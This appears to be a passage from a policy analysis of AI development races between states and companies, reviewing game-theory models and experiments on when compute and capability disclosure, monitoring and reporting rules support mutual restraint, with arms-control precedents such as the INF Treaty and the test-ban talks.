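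South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a case in which secrecy kept a close race from becoming more dangerous. But it isn't obvious who the close rival was, since the US and the Soviet Union were far ahead. Secrecy also protected South Africa from sanctions and possible attack, and neither of those risks is related to how carefully a rival would have built its own bomb.

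The *Non-Proliferation Treaty* is an example of a large and public gap. Most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and have chosen not to race, including some, such as Argentina and Brazil, that had the technical ability to build a bomb. In return, the treaty gives them access to peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* models such a bargain, in which a follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In that model, when the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain prevents a race only for some sizes of gap. Knowledge of the gap may therefore help by making a deal possible, as well as by discouraging the follower.

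A large capability gap doesn't always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, found that a follower waits until it has caught up before deploying if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the study as finding that a larger gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A state that finds its rival's victory intolerable may take desperate risks because it is far behind.

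The atomic bomb best illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It became secretive, spent heavily, and went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried about igniting the atmosphere. Greater certainty wasn't the only change, though, because enmity had also risen when the US entered the war.

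Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, which is probably the most attractive historical argument for disclosure. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite an account that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. The project had its own momentum by then, so information that might have prevented the race came too late to slow it.

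### A laboratory race

Historical cases are few and hard to compare, so researchers have also put people in artificial races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps, compared with one for a safe choice, and earned more that round.

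A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, or the two players shared it if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. A likely reason is that one unsafe step can win the race. Even in the highest-risk group, a player who takes one unsafe step in nine rounds against an always-safe rival wins with only a 10% chance of a setback. That player earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout and sharing the prize.

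Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. In a simple analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the most detailed analysis, they were 1.8 times as high for players who had just made a safe choice themselves.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe, a lead was associated with slightly more unsafe behaviour. The simple analysis, which ignores these differences, showed no clear effect of being ahead or behind.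 Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these patterns as exploratory and warn against treating them as proof of causation.

The experiment can't show whether disclosure makes a race safer, because every player saw the rival's choices, risk and progress throughout. Testing this would require a second group of players who saw only their own. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the models hurts everyone. The experiment does suggest that people react strongly to a rival's carelessness, but states in both race models can't observe it before they choose.

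### What the models leave out

Neither model includes a state reporting how much safety it has chosen. When capability is public, each state can work out exactly how much safety its rival will choose, because both are perfectly rational and know the same facts, so they would learn nothing new from a report. Real governments can't make that calculation, so a report of the share of compute used for safety, if reliable, would give them information that a report of total compute doesn't.

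It isn't clear that this would make them safer. In the example without luck, a follower that saw the leader choose 60% safety would take the chance to overtake. Evidence that a rival neglects safety could be dangerous too. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they fear a disaster, and the more careful state lowers its safety when its rival is careless. Such evidence would therefore lead the careful state to cut its own safety, unless it could respond in some way other than racing.

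The models also treat capability as fixed, so a state that learns it is behind can respond only by cutting safety. A real state could also buy more chips, steal a rival's methods or move researchers from another project. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In that model, more resources per company always bring powerful AI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below a critical value. A compute report that led both sides to buy more chips could therefore have effects that a model with fixed capability would leave out.

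In the basic model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because both the US and China would be running powerful systems long before either had won. When the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, each state still bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets less of the benefit. Both states then reduce their safety from 80% to 44% when μ = 1.44, η = 0.9, capability is unknown and luck plays no part.

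There may also be more than two competitors. At the same values and without luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 20% for two teams and 68% for five when capability is unknown. When capability is private or public, the risk is 49% for two teams and about 74% for five. An agreement between two governments would still leave several companies racing within each country, and a public report would inform all of them.

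Governments may not choose safety on a continuous scale either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar formula for the chance of winning, but each country either joins a moratorium or races with a fixed safety level of 0.85. Racing against a country that has paused is worth as much as an extra lead of 0.15. With only two options, a small change in a government's estimate of the gap might make no difference, or might be enough to end a moratorium.

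Perhaps the most important simplification is that each state chooses only once, at the same time as its rival. Real competitors can slow down for a few months, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two companies that can adjust their speed at any time. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for such companies to maintain a slower pace.

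## Does seeing a rival's progress early help restraint last?

A government that reads its rival's compute reports every few months can slow down and warn that it will speed up again if the rival does. It can carry out that warning only if it sees the rival's progress in time to respond. Three papers from 2026 examine how early it has to see that progress, and why the time to respond may shrink while an agreement is in force.

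### A race without a finish line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two AI companies that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. Neither company ever wins. Each simply earns more when its own capability is higher and less when its rival's is:

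profit rate = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Because α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance equally.

Safety research also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The point it has reached is called the safety threshold, and it is a level of capability, not an amount of compute. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the leading company is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. If the leading company is above the threshold when it pauses, the danger lasts until safety research catches up.

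The companies can race, both at speed 1, or they can pace themselves, both at speed g, and stay exactly at the threshold. If one is ahead when pacing begins, it waits for the other to draw level. Whether they race or pace in equilibrium depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters strike above the threshold:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are
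- above (1 − g)α, only pacing is

Racing adds 1 − g to a company's speed. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), since each loses something to the other's progress. When the hazard is lower than that, racing is worth the danger to both, and they have no reason to cooperate. A company that speeds up alone gains more, (1 − g)α. When the hazard is between these two values, each company races if it expects the other to race, although both would be better off pacing. When the hazard is above the higher value, a company in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

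In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a company's expected future profits are worth 16% more under pacing than under racing, but neither company can get that gain by slowing down alone. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because racing then offers less extra speed. If safety research moved at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

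(If the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the comparison uses an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.)

These results assume that each company reacts only to the current state of the race. If companies can also react to what happened earlier, they can sustain pacing with a grim trigger, under which both pace until one stops and then both race forever. This works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing, provided the threat to race is credible. But companies that react to the past can also take turns at risky development, which for some values can earn them more than pacing.

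Pacing also depends on where the companies start. If the leader is already far above the safety threshold, it keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research. The strategy requires the leader to let its rival catch up. A government that values its lead for military reasons may not accept that, even if a company that cares only about profits would.

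### How a lag makes secret racing attractive

In the analysis so far, each company sees the other's progress immediately. Real companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a lag L, during which a new model earns nothing, causes no risk and is invisible to the rival. A company that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unseen for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g) × L. The rival will race too once it notices, but by then it can't close the gap.

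The table uses the same values as before and a constant hazard above the threshold. The longest lags are calculated from the paper's formulas. One unit of time is how long a racing company takes to add one unit of capability.

| Hazard above the threshold | Can pacing last? | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | None is short enough |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.61 |
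| 1 or more | Yes | Any |

The tolerable lag is about seven times longer at a hazard of 0.9 than at 0.6. A company that races in secret also exposes itself to the disaster, so greater danger discourages secret racing and reduces the need for monitoring. Visibility matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

This gives companies a selfish reason to commit to openness. If a company can't hide its internal progress, it gains less by cheating. Its rival knows this and can slow down with less risk, which benefits them both. The paper suggests that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could provide this kind of visibility. But openness only makes pacing possible and doesn't guarantee it. Racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so two companies that each expect the other to race could both race even when they can see each other's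 progress.

A compute report could shorten the lag if it arrived before the AI model was released. A rival that learns of a large training run when it starts has months more to respond than one that waits for the release. However, a compute report gives only a rough indication of capability, which the companies in the theoretical model observe directly.

### When a stop is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a simpler choice with a harsher consequence. Two companies advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, and a company that stops can't start again. The danger comes only from advancing the most capable technology, so it ends when both have stopped. A company that stops alone loses business to its rival and is still at risk.

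If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the level at which it would stop even if it believed that its rival's technology would stay where it was. At that ceiling, a company can stop knowing that its rival will see this and want to stop too. The ceiling can still be high. In one example, it is about 1.0 units of technology if the companies always split the market equally, and about 3.5 if the better technology wins a larger share.

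Now suppose news of a stop takes time to arrive. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race forever and a disaster is certain. If the delay is short enough, both always stop eventually, but each prefers the other to stop first, so they overshoot the ceiling while they wait. The expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

Even slow monitoring can be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a continued race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, but monitoring is fast enough if its average delay is below 15 units. Racing is so dangerous in this example that stopping first is worthwhile even if the rival has only a small chance of noticing in time.

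That example assumes that each company is certain the other will behave rationally. If the rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees, faster monitoring has two opposing effects. It helps a company that wants to stop first, because the rival finds out sooner. It hurts companies that have agreed to stop on the same day, because each needs to carry on only a little longer to check that the other has really stopped, and so is more tempted to do it.

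Suppose each company sees only an 8% chance that the other is the rational type. If the average monitoring delay is more than 2.3 units, stopping together is possible. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is an endless race. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile and cooperation is possible again. Speeding up monitoring from slow to moderately fast can therefore destroy an agreement that was possible under slow monitoring.

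By the paper's formulas, the trap exists in this example only if each side's confidence in the other is between about 7% and 12%. Very few governments would sign an agreement with a partner they trusted so little. But if the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the range moves to about 34–42%, which is a more plausible level of trust between rivals. Both ranges are narrow, but the trap shows that better monitoring doesn't always help.

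### Why the response window shrinks

Both models keep the delay constant throughout the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when the time available to respond, called the response window, gets shorter. This window is the time between the start of a rival's secret advance and the point when that advance becomes decisive, minus the time the other side needs to restart its own programme.

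In his main example, a leading and a following country agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind. If it started cheating on the first day and the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is twice its original lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading, and this help fades as the follower gets closer.

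Neither country becomes more capable during the pause, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns to compute, so research capacity doubles once a year. A follower that waits before it cheats has the same distance to cover and more chips to cover it with:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
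| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

After two years, research capacity is four times as large, but the catch-up time has only halved, because more compute doesn't make the leader's ideas spread faster.

A government that tracks only the capability gap would notice no change over these two years. Reports on single training runs wouldn't reveal the problem either, since neither side declares any during a pause. Reports of total compute would, because they show the growing stock of chips that shortens the window.

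### From the window to an end date

Whether a shorter window is still long enough depends on how tempting it is to cheat and how much the countries will put into catching each other. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it stays paused while its rival advances. A country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own research, since 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the cheating country then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

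Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because the gamble is then worth no more than cooperation:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

In the model, monitoring discovers a secret advance at an average rate of m per month and costs each country 27 × m. With a 12-month window, a rate of 0.032 gives the necessary 32% chance of discovery. That rate is slow, averaging about one discovery every 31 months, and costs each country 0.86.

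A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race (2.5 minus 1.0), so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. This spending limit caps monitoring at 0.056 discoveries per month. At that rate, monitoring takes 6.89 months, the critical window, to reach a 32% chance of discovery. The follower's catch-up time drops below this window 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, the countries could still deter cheating, but only by spending more than the agreement is worth to them. At month 24, for example, each would have to spend 1.8 to gain 1.5.

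Plan A's main pause would last five years, about three times as long. Gan tests several ways in which the end date could move:

| Change to the example | Cooperation is supportable through |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
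| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the limit is month 31.8, because the pause is due to end soon afterwards, before a cheater could catch up.

Under matched safety research, the follower must do as much safety research as the leader while the agreement lasts. In the example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes a little less tempting and monitoring a little more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The extra six and a half months come from the agreement's higher value, since the follower could still catch up just as fast.

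More evenly matched countries have less time. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original monitoring cost an agreement couldn't begin. At half the cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and an agreement becomes possible, at least for a while. If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead on the first day. Cooperation then depends on how large a decisive lead has to be. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if the cheat needs 12 months of full-speed progress, but no agreement is possible if it needs only six.

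### How much the dates can bear

These dates are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is also an assumption. The direction of the effect depends on fewer assumptions, namely that compute keeps growing while capability does not advance, and that more compute makes a secret project faster. If an agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months instead of shrinking.

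The example is weaker in how it defines "decisive", because it treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having gained the strategic prize. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because it has far more research capacity and the follower has no one to learn from once it is in front. A secret advance by the follower therefore isn't decisive if only the final milestone matters. Timing does matter for countries that could use a temporary lead, for instance to attack the other's computers.

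In this model, monitoring that is enough to deter cheating is still far from enough to prevent it. With a 32% chance of being caught, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% with a 12-month window, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that thinks a successful breakout would be catastrophic may not find it reassuring that cheating is unprofitable on average.

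The threat to restart must also be believable. In the main example, a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses the risks in his underlying scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance, and a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than race. The follower could then cheat without fear of a response. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and at the original monitoring cost, cooperation can be supported only from then until month 10.4. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, greater danger always favours pacing, because the companies gain only extra profit until the disaster comes, while Gan's follower can win a strategic prize worth a large risk.

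Gan also leaves out the harm a country suffers if inspections reveal to a rival where its data centres are, how its chips are connected or which methods it uses. His monitoring cost covers resources such as inspectors and equipment. He cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that proves compliance can also threaten security. Including this harm could easily change the result. In the example, an agreement becomes impossible from the start if monitoring costs about 74% more than assumed, and a country could well consider the loss of secrecy as bad as an increase of that size.

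The models also leave out false alarms. Discoveries in Gan's model are always true, and the companies in the pacing model observe each other accurately, though with a delay. If each monthly report had a 1% chance of wrongly suggesting a secret advance, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years would be 45%. Under a grim trigger, that mistake would start a permanent race, so real governments would need to investigate before responding, which would leave them less time to respond.

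### Why disclosure helps in one kind of model and harms in another

In one-shot models such as the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that learns the race is close can respond only by giving up safety. In the repeated models, it can offer to slow down for as long as its rival does. The results are compatible because the models describe different situations, and a real rivalry may move from one to the other.

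The most important difference is whether a government can respond in time. If a country needs eight months to notice a secret advance and restart its own research, but the advance becomes decisive after six, its threat to respond is not credible. It must decide in advance how fast to go, as in a one-shot race. On Gan's numbers, an agreement could start with a comfortable margin for responding and lose it within two years without any violation.

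A second difference is how close the race is to ending. The companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* always have future profits to lose, so the threat of future racing continues to deter them. If one side expects to win outright next month, it has little reason to care how the other will behave afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter most in the final stages of a race, which is also when the threat of future racing is weakest. A reporting rule might therefore support restraint for years and then become dangerous near the end.

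The models also differ in what states learn about a rival, which is its strength in the one-shot models and its actions in the repeated ones. Compute reports can provide either kind of information. An inspector's confirmation that a data centre trained no large models in March shows restraint but little about strength. If a state declares that it has two million chips, its rivals learn how strong it is but not whether it is holding back.

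Finally, for restraint to last, both sides must think racing is worse than slowing down. If the US and China each thought the danger was below the lower cutoff, neither would want to slow down, even if reports gave each perfect information about the other.

Little direct evidence shows which kind of model fits AI better. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race tended to copy their rivals, which is consistent with conditional restraint. But they also copied unsafe choices, so visibility can spread recklessness as well as caution.

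### Reporting intervals and thresholds

If the one-shot models apply and the race is likely to be close and decisive, reports should be infrequent and vague. Two states might confirm once a year that they have no training run above 10^26 FLOP, without giving totals that would show who was ahead. A high threshold helps here, because a report that covers only the largest runs reveals less about smaller differences. If the states are probably far apart, or luck matters a lot, they can safely disclose more.

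Conditional restraint requires frequent reports. In the worst case, a country starts to cheat the day after it files a report, so the interval between reports plus the time needed to check them and restart must be shorter than the rival's catch-up time. Suppose checking takes two months and restarting takes one. With Gan's catch-up times, the longest safe interval is nine months at the start of the pause, 5.6 months after a year and 2.7 months after two years. Annual reports would be too infrequent from the beginning, but quarterly reports would be frequent enough for most of the first two years.

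That calculation assumes that the first report after the cheating starts exposes it. If each report has only a one-in-five chance of doing so, two reports have to fall within the window for the chance of detection to reach the 32% that deters cheating in Gan's example. Quarterly reports would then be enough for only about the first ten months. Gan suggests that a longer agreement could tighten its detection standard over time or schedule an earlier restart.

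Conditional restraint also calls for a low threshold, at least early in a pause. In Gan's example, the follower's own research is only as productive as 1.7% of the leader's compute would make it, and the rest of its progress comes from the leader's ideas. If the leader had a million chips, that would equal 17,000 chips. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second each, 17,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in less than two days, 10^25 in 17 days and 10^26 in about five and a half months. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a secret project that started on the first day could use up more than a third of its 12-month window before it broke the rule, even if it added chips at the rate Gan assumes. A threshold of 10^25 would leave most of the window, although a country could still get around it by splitting the work into smaller runs. The choice of threshold matters less later in the pause. After two years of compute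 doubling every six months, the same project would have about 272,000 chips and reach 10^26 FLOP in 11 days.

States could try to combine the two approaches by reporting often on what their chips are doing and less often on how many they have. But if compute doubles every six months, a year-old total is only a quarter of the current one, and a rival relying on it would overestimate how much time it had to respond. An agreement that depends on having time to respond therefore needs fairly recent totals, which also show each side how close the race is.

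## What would make rivals accept a reporting rule?

A government may want recent compute totals from its rival but refuse to share its own. Arms control has long had the same difficulty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms, when arming is expensive and they could negotiate the same outcome without it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that states refuse such inspections because the inspectors would also learn things useful to their own government in a war or an arms race.

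### Proving compliance without giving too much away

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. An agreement has to satisfy a *transparency requirement*, meaning that monitoring is good enough to make cheating a bad bet. It also has to satisfy a *security requirement*, meaning that the monitoring state doesn't learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, cheating is a bad bet if

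(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit the agreement creates, G is what a cheater gains by succeeding instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

With the invented values λ = 10%, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, monitoring has to detect at least 22% of attempts. If success is worth twice as much (G = 80), the minimum rises to 67%. If inspectors could detect at most 50% of attempts without learning too much, an agreement would be possible in the first case but not in the second. The second case is more worrying because a secret lead in AI could be worth a great deal.

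If monitoring revealed nothing useful, an agreement would always be possible in the model, because the states could keep adding inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This holds even if the monitoring state would be slow to respond, because it is no worse off with the agreement than without one. A leader that had paused its own AI research would be in a weaker position, because it would have given up progress during the pause.

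The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles (the INF Treaty) is the most useful of Coe and Vaynman's cases for thinking about compute. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites couldn't reliably track them. In the early 1980s the US proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, expecting inspectors to study weapons the treaty didn't cover. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

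In the second round of talks, the US proposed access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both sides accepted the risk that some violations might escape notice.

It is hard to say how much the sensor contributed. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's strength. This change in political judgement came under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Vaynman puts more weight on such changes in her later book. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible.

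### What compute reports would expose

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an analysis for the defence website War on the Rocks, places AI data centres between two older cases, missile silos and fermenters. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. A large data centre is as visible as a silo, but its chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military in the same week.

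To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask about chip numbers, connections, network traffic and the training itself. Daley points out that the answers could also show how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company organises its training. A rival could also use a list of data centres to choose targets for an attack. Coe and Vaynman think a similar worry explains why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

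A state that is behind may have as much to hide as one that is ahead. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of these shortages, it might have stopped believing that Britain could protect it from Germany. Likewise, if China declared its total number of chips, it could reveal how badly export controls had hurt it, or how well it had got around them.

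The same report can also disadvantage one side more than the other. Outsiders can already trace most American companies' chips, so China would probably learn less about the US from a declaration of totals than the US would learn about China. Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in the Cold War, when the more open US favoured inspections and the more closed Soviet Union resisted them.

Inspectors usually need more access to be more certain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that when inspectors had only power readings, an operator determined to deceive them could hide work worth at least 41% of a machine's declared capacity. Under the most restrictive conditions, which let inspectors re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

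### A rule on declaring large training runs

Daley examines a hypothetical agreement under which the US and China would declare every training run above a threshold in advance. Undeclared runs of that size would be illegal, but declared ones could go ahead under monitoring. Companies would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and could request site access if something looked wrong. The agreement is meant to give each side warning, so neither has to slow down.

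A reporting rule appeals to a government that expects both countries to keep advancing and doubts that a small lead will last. The government gives up the chance to surprise its rival but is less likely to be surprised itself. But a leader that expects its advantage to become permanent has little reason to join, because warning gives the follower time to prevent that. Daley adds that the follower may welcome the rule for the same reason. Better inspection technology would not help, because the leader objects to the warning itself.

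Timing may therefore matter, because two governments that don't know which of them will be ahead in three years can both see the rule as insurance. The first accurate reports could end that uncertainty and give whichever government is ahead a reason to leave.

Some Americans already argue as Daley's confident leader would. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, claims that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American companies would mostly obey the law. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) takes the same side. Both are advocacy, and being behind isn't evidence that China intends to cheat. If monitoring were good enough, Chinese intentions would matter much less. But opponents could stop an American president from signing even if they are wrong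 about China.

### Better monitoring can leak more

Satellites and automated analysis can replace some inspectors, which ought to make monitoring less intrusive. But Daley warns that the same tools let rivals learn more from whatever a state discloses. A series of summary figures may show how often a company runs large experiments, and interruptions in the supply of working chips may show how reliable a country's data centres are. A rival can combine such details with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, and store them until it has better AI to analyse them.

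Even yes-or-no answers reveal more as they accumulate. If a state reports each month whether it is doing a training run above 10^26 FLOP, its rival learns roughly when each run starts and ends. If inspectors could choose a new threshold for every question, seven answers would be enough to find the size of a run between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP to within about 8%. A rule meant to reveal little therefore has to fix the threshold and limit the number of questions.

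Daley describes a loop in which these fears reinforce each other. A state that worries about leaks restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. Politicians in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which make the first state worry more about leaks. Daley does not measure how strong the loop is, and governments can sometimes escape it, as they did with the missile treaty, when a narrower inspection satisfied both sides after a broader one had failed.

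Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Inspectors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile government.

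### Three inspections or seven

Even with a perfect filter, rivals could disagree about how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the US and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would require an on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the US asked for seven.

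If there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites. Neither number of visits is obviously right, because the choice depends on how tempting the tests are, how serious the consequences of being caught are, and how much an inspector might learn about things other than testing.

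Daley stresses that neither number, three or seven, came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Besides the number, the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

Opponents of a complete ban also pointed to a real technical problem. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This would have been difficult and might have left other traces, but opponents could assume the easiest conditions and call the ban unverifiable. Opponents of a compute agreement could similarly point to a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a rival can rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that legal, commercial and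 sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do.

To make this harder, Daley wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. They would agree in advance what kinds of evasion to test, and a panel both trusted would publish the uncertainties but not instructions for cheating. The scientists who developed the monitoring concepts later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set a precedent, but their work took two decades.

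### Sharing knowledge with the follower

*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, describes a bargain in which the leader would share some discoveries and the follower would give up a dangerous line of research. A leader that objects to giving warning might still accept this bargain because it would stay ahead.

Both states start with some knowledge of AI, but the leader has more. Each new discovery is useful in itself and has a small chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the follower, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both abandon it for good.

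The leader is then sure to reach the breakthrough first. The follower gets for free a growing supply of technology that the leader has already tested. Both have fewer accidents.

The leader could offer money instead of knowledge, but the gap would then widen until the follower was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would start racing while it still had a chance, and a leader that expected the race would stop paying even earlier. For some values, this reasoning rules out the deal from the start. One large payment fails too, because the follower could take it and race anyway. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the follower close enough to threaten a race.

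In one example in *The IAEA Solution*, the bargain works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the follower would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it would stop sharing. This middle range appears when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable and the breakthrough matters a lot. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, sometimes without any sharing, but if they are worth too much, no gap does.

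Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. In the same example, a state that loses the race is worse off by 4 units per period. If the loss is only 1 unit, the leader won't share at any gap, because it would rather risk losing. One might expect the opposite from the one-shot race models, in which a greater dislike of losing leads to less safety.

For some parameter values, the bargain holds even if the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research. For others, it holds if the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, in which case the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. Stafford and Trager test these two cases separately, so the results don't show that a bargain would hold if both applied at once.

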